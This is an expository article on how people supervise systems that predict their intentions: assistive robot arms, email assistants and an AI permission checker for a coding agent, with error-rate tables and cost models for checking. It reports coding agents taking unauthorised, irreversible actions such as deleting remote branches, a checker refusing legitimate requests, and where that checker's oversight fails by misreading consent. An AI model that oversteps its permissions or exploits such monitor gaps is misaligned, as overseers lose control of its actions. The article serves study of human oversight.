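# How people supervise a system that predicts their intentions when its accuracy is high on some tasks and low on others

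## Systems that predict what a user wants, and the people who supervise them

An intent predictor is a learned system that infers what a user wants or would approve, and acts or helps on that basis. Assistive robot arms, email assistants and the permission checkers of coding agents are all intent predictors. They spare the user from spelling everything out. A push on a joystick is enough to send an arm towards a cup, and an email assistant with a record of forty deleted newsletters can delete the next one without being asked. But they can also guess the user's intent wrong, a mistake that a tool following explicit commands cannot make because it doesn't guess.

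The user is mostly responsible for catching those mistakes. This is hard because these systems tend to be very accurate on common tasks and less accurate on rare ones, while users form their impression of a system mainly from the common ones. Someone who has seen a few hundred correct actions has some reason to check less. Whether they keep checking where the system is weak depends partly on what it predicts, what it lets them see and what they can still stop.

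### An arm that infers the object

Robotics has the longest experience with people supervising systems that predict what they want. In shared control, also called shared autonomy, a person and a program both send commands to one robot, and a rule combines the two. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a review by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces the term "shared control" to work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, when time delays and poor sensing ruled out steering robots in space directly. Of the 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 that it covers, 49 dealt with assistive robots, more than with any other application. A robot arm with six or seven joints can move in far more ways than a joystick can, so steering it unaided is slow and demanding.

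The program predicts which object the user wants to grasp. Its evidence is the movement of the joystick, together with a camera's view or some other record of what is within reach. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, set out a typical procedure, in which the program holds a probability for each candidate object and revises all of them after every movement:

new probability of an object ∝ old probability × likelihood of this movement from a user who wants that object

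Suppose a system starts by giving a 50% probability that the user wants a tissue and 50% that they want a nearby cup. The user pushes slightly left, a movement twice as likely from someone who wants the tissue. The probability for the tissue rises to 67%, and a second such push raises it to 80%. The system estimates how likely each movement is using a simple model in which people usually, but not always, choose movements that bring the hand nearer to their goal with little effort. The route so far can matter as much as the current position. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) points out that if the user's path would be a long detour to the nearest object, the user probably wants a different one.

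The program then has to turn its guess into motion. Dragan and Srinivasa describe this as blending:

robot's motion = (1 − α) × user's command + α × program's command

When the weight α is 0, the user steers alone, and when it is 1, the program does. At α = 0.5, if the user steers forwards and the program steers left equally hard, the result is diagonal movement. α normally grows with the program's confidence, and designers choose how steeply. A timid system adds little help even at high confidence, and an aggressive one adds a lot even at low confidence. In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir, 2020), the system starts helping once it gives one goal a probability above 50%.

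A system that waits until it is confident of the user's goal can leave the user without help for much of a task. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) had users spear bites of food from a plate. A system that waited until it was confident which bite the user wanted took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its threshold, and it helped for only 31% of the time. Their alternative turned the fork and moved it towards all the bites together, which helps whichever one the user wants.

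The user sees the arm move but not the probabilities behind the motion, and the motion may not show which object the program has inferred, because the shortest path to the tissue can also be a path towards the cup. According to Liu and colleagues, users keep steering when the guess is right because they cannot tell that they could stop, and they notice a wrong guess only once the arm has visibly gone astray. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people shelved groceries and sorted recycling with a robot arm, sometimes with a screen or a voice announcing the inferred object. With the announcement, the inferred object matched the intended one for more of the time and changed less often during a trial. Listing every candidate with its probability worked no better than drawing one box around the leading candidate.

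The main way to stop the arm is to steer against it, which people can do. *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) describes a public trial in which participants managed to pick up a cup although the assistance deliberately pulled towards the wrong goals. Letting go of the joystick is a less reliable way to stop the arm. Brooks and Szafir note that when a system blends the user's and the program's commands at a fixed, middling weight, an idle joystick only slows the arm. In the design of Liu and colleagues, an idle joystick gives the program full control, even if the user let go in alarm.

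### An assistant that learns from an inbox

An email assistant predicts whether its user would delete a message, file it, answer it or leave it for later. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes a mail clerk and a calendar manager, built at the MIT Media Laboratory, that learned by recording what the user did in each situation. For a message, the situation included the sender and receiver, the Cc list, keywords in the subject line, and whether the user had read or answered it. When a new message came in, the program found the few most similar situations in its memory and predicted the action that went with them. It measured similarity as a weighted sum over the features, so a match on the sender added more to the total if the sender had been a good guide to what the user did with earlier mail. The program also computed its confidence in the prediction, which was high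 when there were many close precedents and they agreed. Thresholds set by the user determined whether a given level of confidence led the program to suggest the action or carry it out.

The mail clerk could justify a suggestion by pointing to similar earlier messages. On request, it also listed every action it had taken without asking, and the user could mark any that it should not repeat. But this report covered only actions already taken. Beforehand, the user could reject suggestions, but could prevent an action that had cleared the higher threshold only by raising that threshold.

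Maes and Kozierok expected the method to work only where a user's behaviour repeats itself and differs from other people's. Repetition is the condition that matters for supervision, because when a message is unlike any in memory, the program has to predict from messages that are only distantly similar or report low confidence.

Current assistants use language models instead of the hand-picked features. *Conversational Customization of Productivity Systems* (2026) presents a Gmail assistant whose language model sorts mail using the user's own categories and past examples, and the user can see and change each decision. Other systems try to infer the goals behind a user's behaviour. The desktop assistant in *Deep Personalization* (2026) collects detailed rules from one person's behaviour, and a model then condenses them into statements about what that person is trying to achieve and when they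 want help. The phone assistant in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) infers goals from the apps a user opens and the notifications that arrive, and proposes a task when it is confident or when a notification calls for one.

Commercial versions show the user much less. *Claude Duet*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes an agent that handles inbox, calendar and follow-ups and sends the user a message when something needs attention. It launched as a research preview for paying subscribers on a waiting list, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*. In *Blame My AI Agent*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) says he has tried several such assistants and now works from an agent's checklist of the messages he needs to answer. He can still open the full inbox, but nothing on the list shows when the agent has wrongly left a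 message off, so this error is harder to notice than an arm drifting towards the wrong object.

### A checker that judges permission

A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that edits files and runs commands to carry out a programmer's request. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, needs the user's approval before it does either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a second model, the checker, takes over most of these approvals. The checker predicts whether the user has authorised the action the agent is about to take.

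The checker sees only the user's messages and the commands the agent issues. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but mistaken justification cannot sway the checker's verdict. It also removes the output of the agent's tools, because a web page or file might contain planted instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the checker cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

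The checker interprets permission strictly. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. Anthropic wants the checker to block this command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local copies. The checker also treats "can we fix this?" as a question rather than permission to act.

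With auto mode on, the user approves far fewer actions. The agent can read files without approval. It can also edit files inside the project unchecked, since the user can review those edits later through version control, which records successive versions of the code. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project generally go to the checker. When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. The program stops and asks the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. An action that the checker wrongly allows runs without the user being asked.

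### Regions of the task space and forms of supervision

The task space of a system is the whole range of requests or situations it may encounter. (Roboticists also use the term for the space in which a robot's goals and constraints are defined, as opposed to the positions of its joints.) A region is a part of the task space whose tasks resemble one another and on which the system has a similar error rate. For example, reaching for one of two objects at opposite ends of a bare table looks much like reaching for one of two objects side by side. But when the objects are close together, the user's joystick movements reveal less about which one they want. If the robot arm errs more often in that case, the two tasks belong to different regions. Users can see that the tasks are alike but usually can't see the error rates, so they may mistake two regions for one.

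Anthropic decides which actions need the checker by how much damage they could do, whereas regions are defined by how often the system is wrong. Both affect how closely a user should look, and an action that could do a lot of damage may fall in a region where the system is rarely wrong.

Supervision is anything a user does to catch or prevent errors. It takes four forms:

- Prior approval: the system proposes, and nothing happens until the user agrees. Claude Code's default prompts work this way, as did the mail clerk's suggestions.
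- Watching: the user follows what the system is doing while it does it, as the operator of a robot arm does.
- Interruption: the user halts or overrides an action already under way, for instance by steering against the arm.
- Later review: the user inspects the results afterwards, in a report of automated actions or the history of a code project.

Each form of supervision suits different actions. Watching the system prevents errors only if the user can also interrupt it, and how soon they interrupt depends on how closely they watch. Later review works well for a misfiled newsletter, which the user can move back, but poorly for a reply that has already reached a client. Prior approval works for irreversible actions, but it takes the user's attention every time, even when the system is right. It is hardly practical for a robot arm that blends the user's commands with the system's, because the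 commands change from moment to moment.

### Trust, reliance and their failures

Trust is a user's belief that the system will do a given task correctly, while reliance is the act of letting the system's output or action stand. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treating trust as a psychological state and reliance as behaviour. They add that reliance also depends on other pressures, such as saving time and reducing workload.

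People can rely on a system they don't trust, or trust it without relying on it. A manager about to board a flight might send a pile of drafted replies unread, even though she suspects that several are wrong, because she has no time to check them and thinks silence would be worse. Siegler describes the opposite case. He rejects every email his agents draft, "Not because they're bad", but because he isn't ready to let them write in his name. Yet he relies on the same agents to select the messages he needs to see. At first he also checked the inbox himself, but he has since stopped.

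It follows that counting approvals is a poor way to measure trust. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and that figure alone cannot separate people who judged the action sound from people who were in a hurry. Ratings and behaviour can also move separately in experiments. In the study by Belsare and colleagues, every kind of announcement made the inferred goal steadier in both tasks, but ratings of trust rose reliably for only one kind, the single box on the screen, and only in the recycling task. (A steadier goal is not quite the same thing as reliance, though it does reflect how people steered.)

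Over-reliance means accepting the system's output or action when it is wrong or when the user should have checked it. The first criterion is about the outcome and the second is about the user's decision, so a case can meet one without meeting the other. A user who sensibly checks only a sample of low-stakes actions will sometimes let a wrong one through, which counts as over-reliance by outcome even though the decision was reasonable. Sending a contract unread counts as over-reliance by decision, even if the contract happens to be correct.

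Complacency means watching an automatic system less closely than its error rate and the stakes warrant, and missing errors as a result. It is only one cause of over-reliance. Someone may read a draft carefully and still approve a mistake because they don't know enough to recognise it. The manager at the airport isn't complacent in the usual sense either, since she knows that errors are likely and has made a choice under pressure. Whether she chose well depends on how serious the consequences of the errors are.

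### A thousand messages

One invented case makes these distinctions easier to work with. An email assistant handles 1,000 messages for one user. For each message it predicts what the user would want done, and the prediction is right if it matches what the user would have chosen after reading the message properly. The messages fall into three regions:

| Region | Messages | Right action predicted |
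|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 99.5% |
| Unusual | 80 | 90% |
| Rare | 20 | 60% |

Routine messages are the newsletters, receipts and meeting confirmations that arrive every week. An unusual message might be a client's request to move a deadline. A rare one might be a supplier's notice of new bank details, or a lawyer's letter about a dispute the assistant has no record of. The messages arrive mixed together and unlabeled, and the user has to decide which of the assistant's actions to check.

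## How a predictor's accuracy differs across its tasks

To decide which of the 1,000 messages to check, the user needs to know where the assistant tends to go wrong. The error boundary is the division between the inputs a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define it as a function:

f : (x, h(x)) → {T, F}

Here x is the input, h(x) is what the system does with it, and f returns T if that action was correct and F if it wasn't. For example, when x is a newsletter and h(x) is "delete", f returns T if the user would have deleted it too. The error boundary differs from the decision boundary, which separates inputs the system treats differently. The email assistant's decision boundary separates the messages it deletes from the messages it keeps, and there can be mistakes on both sides.

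Sometimes a short rule describes the whole error boundary. A program that predicts which patients will return to hospital might be wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure and right about everyone else. Usually the boundary is blurrier, and the program gets, say, one in ten of those young patients right. Bansal and colleagues give three reasons for the blurriness. A model that learns a simple general pattern will get some cases wrong that don't quite fit it. The person and the program may have different information, so two cases that look identical to a doctor can differ in the program's records. And the outcome may depend on something missing from the data, such as whether the patient takes their medication.

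With a blurred boundary, the useful quantity is an error rate for each region:

error rate of a region = probability that the output is wrong, given that the input falls in that region

The overall error rate is the average of these rates, weighted by how many inputs fall in each region.

### Average and regional accuracy

For the email assistant, the calculation looks like this:

| Region | Messages | Error rate | Expected errors | Share of all errors |
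|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 0.5% | 4.5 | 22% |
| Unusual | 80 | 10% | 8 | 39% |
| Rare | 20 | 40% | 8 | 39% |
| All | 1,000 | 2.05% | 20.5 | 100% |

The assistant is right 97.95% of the time, but rare messages, which make up 2% of the mail, account for 39% of the errors. An error is 80 times as likely on a rare message as on a routine one.

Overall accuracy also changes little when accuracy on rare messages changes. If the assistant got every rare message wrong, its overall accuracy would still be 96.75%. Overall accuracy can even improve while accuracy on rare messages falls. If an update raised accuracy on routine messages from 99.5% to 99.9% and lowered it on rare ones from 60% to 45%, the expected number of errors would fall from 20.5 to 19.9.

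The average accuracy also depends on a person's mix of mail. For someone with 800 routine, 100 unusual and 100 rare messages, the same assistant would make 54 errors, an accuracy of 94.6%, although it is no worse at any kind of message.

A permission checker can be accurate on one set of tasks and less accurate on another. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested several checkers on two sets of requests. In the first set, each operation appeared in four situations, two where the evidence permitted it and two where it didn't. For example, an employee may issue a refund while she has the authority to, but not after that authority is withdrawn. Two checkers, built on the models Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, were both right on all 160 test items. On the second set, 1,215 requests taken from public examples of access rules, the Qwen checker was right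 99.1% of the time and Safeguard 84.2%. Most of Safeguard's errors were refusals of legitimate requests, a mistake it never made on the first set. It turned down 174 of the 767 legitimate requests, including an employee's request to see an expense claim she had submitted herself.

### Few examples and ambiguous evidence

A predictor can be less accurate on some tasks because it has seen few examples of them. After these 1,000 messages, a program like the MIT mail clerk, which predicts from the most similar earlier messages, would have 900 routine messages to draw on but only 20 rare ones. The rare ones also have little in common, so a notice of new bank details would not help it predict what the user wants done with a lawyer's letter.

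A few examples can help a great deal if they are close to the task. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 12 people use a robot arm on some tasks that it had ready-made skills for and others that it didn't. On their first attempt at an unfamiliar task, users had to steer the arm the whole time. A language model then used a recording of their movements to write a program for that task. By the third attempt, everyone succeeded within the 90-second limit and steered less. Some of this gain may have come from the participants' own practice, since they repeated the unfamiliar tasks only with this system.

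Where a predictor is weak, a shortage of examples also makes its accuracy hard to measure. If the assistant handles 12 of 20 rare messages correctly, a 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy on such messages runs from about 36% to 81%.

More examples help less when the evidence fits several goals. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who starts turning a wheeled robot in a furnished room. The user could want to reach any piece of furniture until the robot heads clearly towards one. The CASPER system asks a model that takes images and text the same question several times, and offers help only if enough answers agree. It made more wrong predictions without that check, and its predictions improved as it received more of the user's movement. So a system's accuracy can rise within a single task, from poor in the first seconds to good near the end.

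The 13 participants also used an older method that infers the goal mainly from which object is nearest. With it, they completed 75% of the door tasks but only 8.3% of the shelf tasks.

Written requests can be ambiguous too. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. When the request named its target, the agents proposed an unauthorised action in 0%, 0% and 3% of cases. When it gave only a range of ticket numbers, the figures were 38%, 63% and 34%. There were only 32 requests of each type, but the gap is large. A user could anticipate it because the request itself is vague.

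### Goals missing from the list

Shared-control programs of the kind described earlier divide 100% of the probability among the objects on a list, even when the user wants something that isn't on it.

Suppose the program's list of goals contains a tissue and a cup, but the user is reaching for a pen. The user's movements so far might have a likelihood of 0.002 if the goal were the tissue and 0.0001 if it were the cup. Both goals explain the movements badly. But once the program scales the two numbers to add up to 100%, the tissue gets about 95%, and a system that helps in proportion to this probability will pull hard towards the tissue.

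Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, demonstrated the problem with a simulated arm. They moved it by the best path towards an unlisted goal, and the probability of one of the listed goals quickly went to 1. Under a rule based on that probability, the user would have had no control left. Their alternative, confidence-aware shared autonomy, scores each goal separately by how much of a detour the user's path would be if that were the goal:

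- The program works out the cost of the best path from the starting point to the goal. For reaching an object, the cost can be the distance to it, added up along the path.
- It then works out the cost of the path the user has taken so far plus the best way of finishing from there.
- The difference between the two is the detour.

The confidence in each goal is then

confidence = (t × k) / (2 × (λ + detour))

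where t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions in which the robot can move, and λ is a constant that stops the confidence from growing without limit when the detour is close to zero. The t is there because small steering errors add up over time, and a long path shouldn't count against a goal merely for being long.

The user's share of control is 1 divided by the confidence in the most likely goal, capped at 100%. At a confidence of 5 the user keeps 20% of the control, and at 1 or below they keep all of it. The confidences don't have to add up to a fixed total, so they can all be low at once, which is how the robot detects that no listed goal fits. It can then ask the user to demonstrate the new task, learn a cost function from the demonstrations and add the task to its list.

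Eleven people used a keyboard to control a simulated arm with the new method, with no assistance, and with ordinary blending, in which the program helps more as the arm gets closer to the predicted goal. When the goal was on the list, the new method was about as good as ordinary blending, and it took less effort and was more accurate than no assistance. The list did not include two other tasks, reaching an unlisted goal and pouring from a cup. On these, the new method took less effort and gave more accurate paths than ordinary blending, which pulled some users to the wrong place and kept them from pouring. Before learning, however, the new method was essentially the same as no assistance because the robot had reduced its assistance.

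After five demonstrations of each task, the robot could help with both. Pouring then took less effort than without assistance, and the arm moved more smoothly. Reaching the unlisted goal also took less effort, but the movement was no smoother or more accurate.

The study was small, and most of the participants were young men with a technical background. Zurek and colleagues also warn that a very unsteady user who wants a listed goal may look like someone doing something new. That matters for assistive arms, because some of the people who need them most can't steer smoothly.

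Later systems work without a goal list written in advance. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) introduces VOSA (vision-only shared autonomy), which makes its own list from a camera on the robot's wrist. An object detector counts the objects in view, a second program groups the camera's depth points into that many clusters, and the centre of each cluster becomes a possible goal. The list changes as objects come and go.

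In one task, 18 people steered a robot to grasp an object behind two others. An assistance system whose fixed list of possible targets contained only the two front objects performed worse than no assistance, and one participant complained, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" Another system, VOSA, was faster and took less effort than the fixed-list system, but 38% of participants still preferred to do this task without assistance.

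VOSA's goals are places rather than tasks. Open-vocabulary methods describe goals in ordinary language, so they can cover "open the oven" as well as "reach the oven". In the system built by Fu and colleagues, a language model keeps proposing goals as the scene changes. If the user's movements point away from all of them, the robot returns full control and the model uses the mismatch when it proposes the next set. In *From Perception to Assistance* (da Silva, Godoy and colleagues, 2026), the operator types the target, such as "wheel valve", and a model finds it in the camera image. This removes most of the guessing about the goal, but the operator has to spell it out.

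The error boundary remains despite this. VOSA depends on the detector counting the objects correctly, which it may not do in poor light, and its designers still specified the places where objects could go. With an open-ended list, there are also more wrong goals that a system could predict. In the study by Fu and colleagues, participants complained that CASPER, which also has open-ended goals, "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal."

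### Changed conditions

A system can also start to fail at tasks it used to handle when the world changes. The VOSA study tested this with a shelving task, in which a helper kept unloading drinks onto a table while the participant used the robot to put them away. The fixed list was correct at the start but became outdated. VOSA needed 1.7% less time and 7.7% less joystick input than the system with the fixed list, and neither difference was statistically significant. In this study, an outdated list reduced performance far less than an incomplete one.

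Updating a predictor can change which cases it gets wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned over a year that a readmission predictor is reliable for elderly patients. Its developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate instead of 95% but makes errors on elderly patients, and the doctor has no way of knowing this.

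That case is invented, but the same paper measured how much real models change with more data. It compared a model trained on 200 examples with one trained on 5,000, and calculated what share of the first model's correct answers the second also got right. For one type of model that predicted deaths in hospital, a standard accuracy score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect rose from 0.68 to 0.77. Yet the second model was right on only 40% of the cases the first had got right.

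Even a change in the format of a system's answers can correct some errors and introduce others. When Jing and colleagues had a checker fill in a fixed form instead of giving only a decision, it usually approved some legitimate requests it had refused before and refused others it had approved. Across the runs, the net change in legitimate requests approved ranged from a loss of 3 to a gain of 27 out of 80.

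### Anthropic's permission checker

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the checker in Claude Code's auto mode, measured separately on three sets of actions. The checker runs every action it receives through a fast filter, set to err on the side of blocking, and then reviews the flagged actions in a slower stage that uses reasoning.

| Actions tested | Type of error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
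|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real unauthorised actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable by removing most of the false alarms, but it also lets through more unauthorised actions. These extra misses would have little effect on a single accuracy figure. If one action in 1,000 were unauthorised, a checker with the first two error rates in the right-hand column would be correct about 99.6% of the time, even though it would miss one in six unauthorised actions.

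The 17% figure is the most relevant to users and also the least certain. It represents about nine missed actions out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample is small because Anthropic collected only dangerous actions that agents attempted in real sessions and that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. It excludes unauthorised actions that nobody noticed, and the checker might do better or worse on those.

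In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the action as dangerous because it would delete something, change shared infrastructure or overwrite the recorded history of the code. However, it wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of proposed changes to the code), and the checker treated this as permission to overwrite history, which the user hadn't mentioned. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the checker treated that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

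The experiments by Yang and colleagues support this diagnosis. On their maintenance tasks, the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved 54%, 93% and 80% of unauthorised actions. Stronger models did not reduce mistakes in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code the misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts and the product treats a refusal as a block. Adding a sentence to each request that stated whose files or jobs the agent could touch, and where, did help. When the checkers judged the same actions again with that sentence, they missed 8% to 26% of the unauthorised ones, compared with 67% to 92% without it. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions.

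These miss rates are much higher than Anthropic's 17%, partly because the requests omitted rules that the agent was expected to follow. For 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so no checker could have had access to it, however capable. Yang and colleagues wrote the extra sentences from the benchmark's answers, whereas a real user would have to think of the restriction beforehand.

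Auto mode was optional when Anthropic published its figures, but it is now Claude Code's default setting, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). Users who keep this default depend on the checker's judgment of what they have agreed to. Since publishing those figures, Anthropic has also compared the checker with human reviewers.

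## When it is reasonable to check less

Checking takes time, and most checks of an accurate system find no errors. Whether a check is worth making depends on how likely an error is, how likely the user is to spot it, and how much harm it would do if nobody did.

### The cost rule

Let p be the chance that the system's action is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, L the loss from an uncaught error, and c the cost of checking. If the user doesn't check, the expected loss is p × L. If they do, they pay c and still lose L whenever they overlook an error, which comes to c + p × (1 − d) × L. The check lowers the total when

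p × d × L > c

Suppose checking an email takes 10 seconds and an uncaught error wastes an hour. If a routine message has a 0.5% chance of an error, a user who would catch 90% of errors saves an average of 0.005 × 0.9 × 3,600 = 16.2 seconds per check, which is more than the check takes. A user who would catch only half saves 9 seconds, which is less than the check takes. An inattentive user therefore has a reason to stop checking routine messages, and attention tends to slip when errors are rare. For a rare message with a 40% chance of an error, even the inattentive user saves an average of 12 minutes per check.

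| Average time saved by one check | L = 1 hour, d = 0.9 | L = 1 hour, d = 0.5 | L = 100 hours, d = 0.9 | L = 100 hours, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (p = 0.5%) | 16.2 seconds | 9 seconds | 27 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Unusual (p = 10%) | 5.4 minutes | 3 minutes | 9 hours | 5 hours |
| Rare (p = 40%) | 21.6 minutes | 12 minutes | 36 hours | 20 hours |

Checking can be worthwhile even when errors are rare, if an error would be serious enough. If an error would waste 100 hours, an inattentive check of a routine message saves, on average, 90 times as much time as it takes.

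If each missed error wastes an hour, the inattentive user saves the most time by checking the 100 unusual and rare messages and skipping the 900 routine ones. The 100 checks take about 17 minutes and save 8 hours. Checking the routine messages too would take another two and a half hours and save only two and a quarter.

The rule assumes that a caught error costs nothing to put right. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, drop that assumption. In their model, a worker who catches an error redoes the task, which takes effort and may fail, so L in the rule becomes

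(benefit of success + loss from failure) × chance that the worker's own attempt succeeds − cost of redoing the task

If an uncorrected error would lose the user an hour, and a correction takes ten minutes and works 80% of the time, catching the error saves 38 minutes on average. The attentive user's average saving from checking a routine message then drops from 16.2 seconds to 10.3, barely more than the time the check takes.

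Workers in this model also choose how hard to look. More effort raises both d and c, but each extra bit catches fewer additional errors than the last. On a routine message, a three-second skim that catches 30% of errors is worthwhile because it saves 5.4 seconds, but a ten-second look that catches half of them isn't. Workers who are poor at spotting errors may do best to hand the task over without checking. Huang and his co-authors prove that the best course can be very different for two workers who differ only slightly in this skill.

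The effort needed to check also varies with the task. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with AI in regulated firms, contrasts copying fields out of documents with work that requires judgement. Checking a copied field takes much less effort than finding it, so the paper concludes that a tool for this work is worth using even if staff review everything. In judgement-heavy work, checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding, and the tool isn't worth using. The rare emails are closer to judgement-heavy work. If a lawyer's letter takes ten minutes to check, an inattentive check saves only two minutes on balance.

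### How often to look at an instrument

Engineers faced a similar question decades ago about people who watch dials in aircraft, spacecraft and chemical plants. An observer can look at only one dial at a time, and so has to decide how soon to return to each.

In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) tested a theory for NASA of how often people need to look at an instrument. John Senders had based the theory on the sampling theorem from communications engineering. Under that theorem, a signal whose fastest component repeats W times a second must be sampled at least 2W times a second to be reconstructed. For example, someone watching a pointer that swings back and forth no faster than once every ten seconds needs to look at it at least every five seconds.

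In *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) recount an early experiment in which Senders had five students watch four dials for an hour a day over 30 days. The students glanced at each dial 0.05 + 2.44W times a second, not far from the theoretical 2W. With six dials, however, the rate was 0.18 + 0.61W. By that formula, people looked at the slowest dial about 0.20 times a second instead of the theoretical 0.06, and at the fastest 0.47 times a second instead of 0.96.

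Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, and found much the same pattern. They also found that whether someone looked at a dial depended on its pointer's position and speed, rather than on a regular schedule.

Only part of this theory carries over to intent predictors. It assumes that every dial matters equally and that a glance reveals the dial's true state. It also bases the need for attention on how fast a dial changes, but the busiest part of the inbox is routine mail, where checking is least useful. A pointer near its limit gives the observer a reason to look again soon, whereas an email assistant's wrong action often looks the same as a correct one.

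*On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a procedure for finding how long a supervisor should wait between looks at a process to get the most value from it. The procedure uses preposterior analysis, which works out the value of information before the supervisor gets it. The supervisor finds the best response to each thing a look might reveal, then averages the gain over all the possible findings. A look is worthwhile if that average gain is greater than what is lost by looking. The procedure assumes that the supervisor resets the controls at every look, using the best information they have. It also needs probabilities for what a look will reveal, and wrong probabilities lead to the wrong interval.

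A simple case shows how the best interval depends on reliability. Suppose an agent works through a long task in steps of t seconds, makes an error at each step with probability q, and has to redo everything from the error onwards. If the user checks every k steps and each check takes c seconds, the agent gets about k/2 steps past an error before the user finds it. Checking and redoing together then cost about

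c/k + q × t × k/2

seconds per step, which is lowest at k = √(2c / (q × t)). With 10-second checks, 20-second steps and an error rate of 2%, the user should check about every 7 steps. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the interval grows to 14. So when the agent becomes four times as reliable, the user should still make half as many checks as before.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a fuller model of this kind in *When Should Users Check?* after watching eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. People typically reviewed the agent's record from the beginning, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. In a second study, 48 people supervised agents that paused for confirmation at points chosen by the model. They finished 13.5% faster than with a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred the pauses. The study did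 not compare the model's timing with a check at every step.

People sometimes look too often. *Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972) describes an experiment in which participants predicted a randomly varying signal and were penalized for looking at it. They avoided long intervals between looks even when these were best. But they had no automatic system to get used to, so the result has little bearing on how people behave after months with a reliable assistant.

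### Whether a missed error shows complacency

Investigators often infer complacency from the errors an operator missed. In 2000, the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that nobody can call an operator complacent without knowing the best rate of checking, because even someone who checks at that rate will miss some failures. A pilot who looks at a warning lamp every ten seconds will miss most flashes that last four seconds, even if ten seconds is the best interval given everything else in the cockpit. *Complacency*, an article by the consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that to use the term is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the fault may lie in the design.

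In the email example, an inattentive user who follows the cost rule checks as much as they should but still misses most of the errors. They skip the routine mail, which has 4.5 expected errors, and catch half of the 16 expected in the rest, so they miss 12.5 of 20.5, or 61%. Someone who looked only at these misses would wrongly conclude that the user had hardly checked.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) argues that researchers who infer complacency only from a missed error can't then use complacency to explain the miss. They can instead compare how often a person monitors the system with how often they should. The paper also notes that shifting attention to other work may be rational when a system is highly reliable. In an earlier experiment that it summarises, the system's reliability affected how well people monitored it when they had several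 tasks, but not when monitoring was their only task. This fits the cost rule, since people with nothing else to do give up little by watching the automation.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes one attempt to calculate the best rate of checking. The model assigned a cost to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation, and was applied to data from earlier experiments. People working with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others did, but they became more efficient over time, which isn't what one would expect if they were growing complacent. The model also implied that the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under the cost rule a lower p always makes a check worth less. Whether someone is judged complacent can therefore depend on the costs the researcher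 puts into the model.

Moray and Inagaki's objection is right about close cases, but an investigator doesn't always need to know the exact optimum to see that someone is far below it. For a rare message with 100 hours at stake, a ten-second check saves 20 hours on average, and skipping it would be unjustified under any plausible change to the numbers. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a railway near Doncaster in 2015, in which track workers walked back from a job without having the line closed. They had walked along it earlier that day without incident and assumed it would be fine again. One safe walk was very little evidence for a decision that put their lives at risk.

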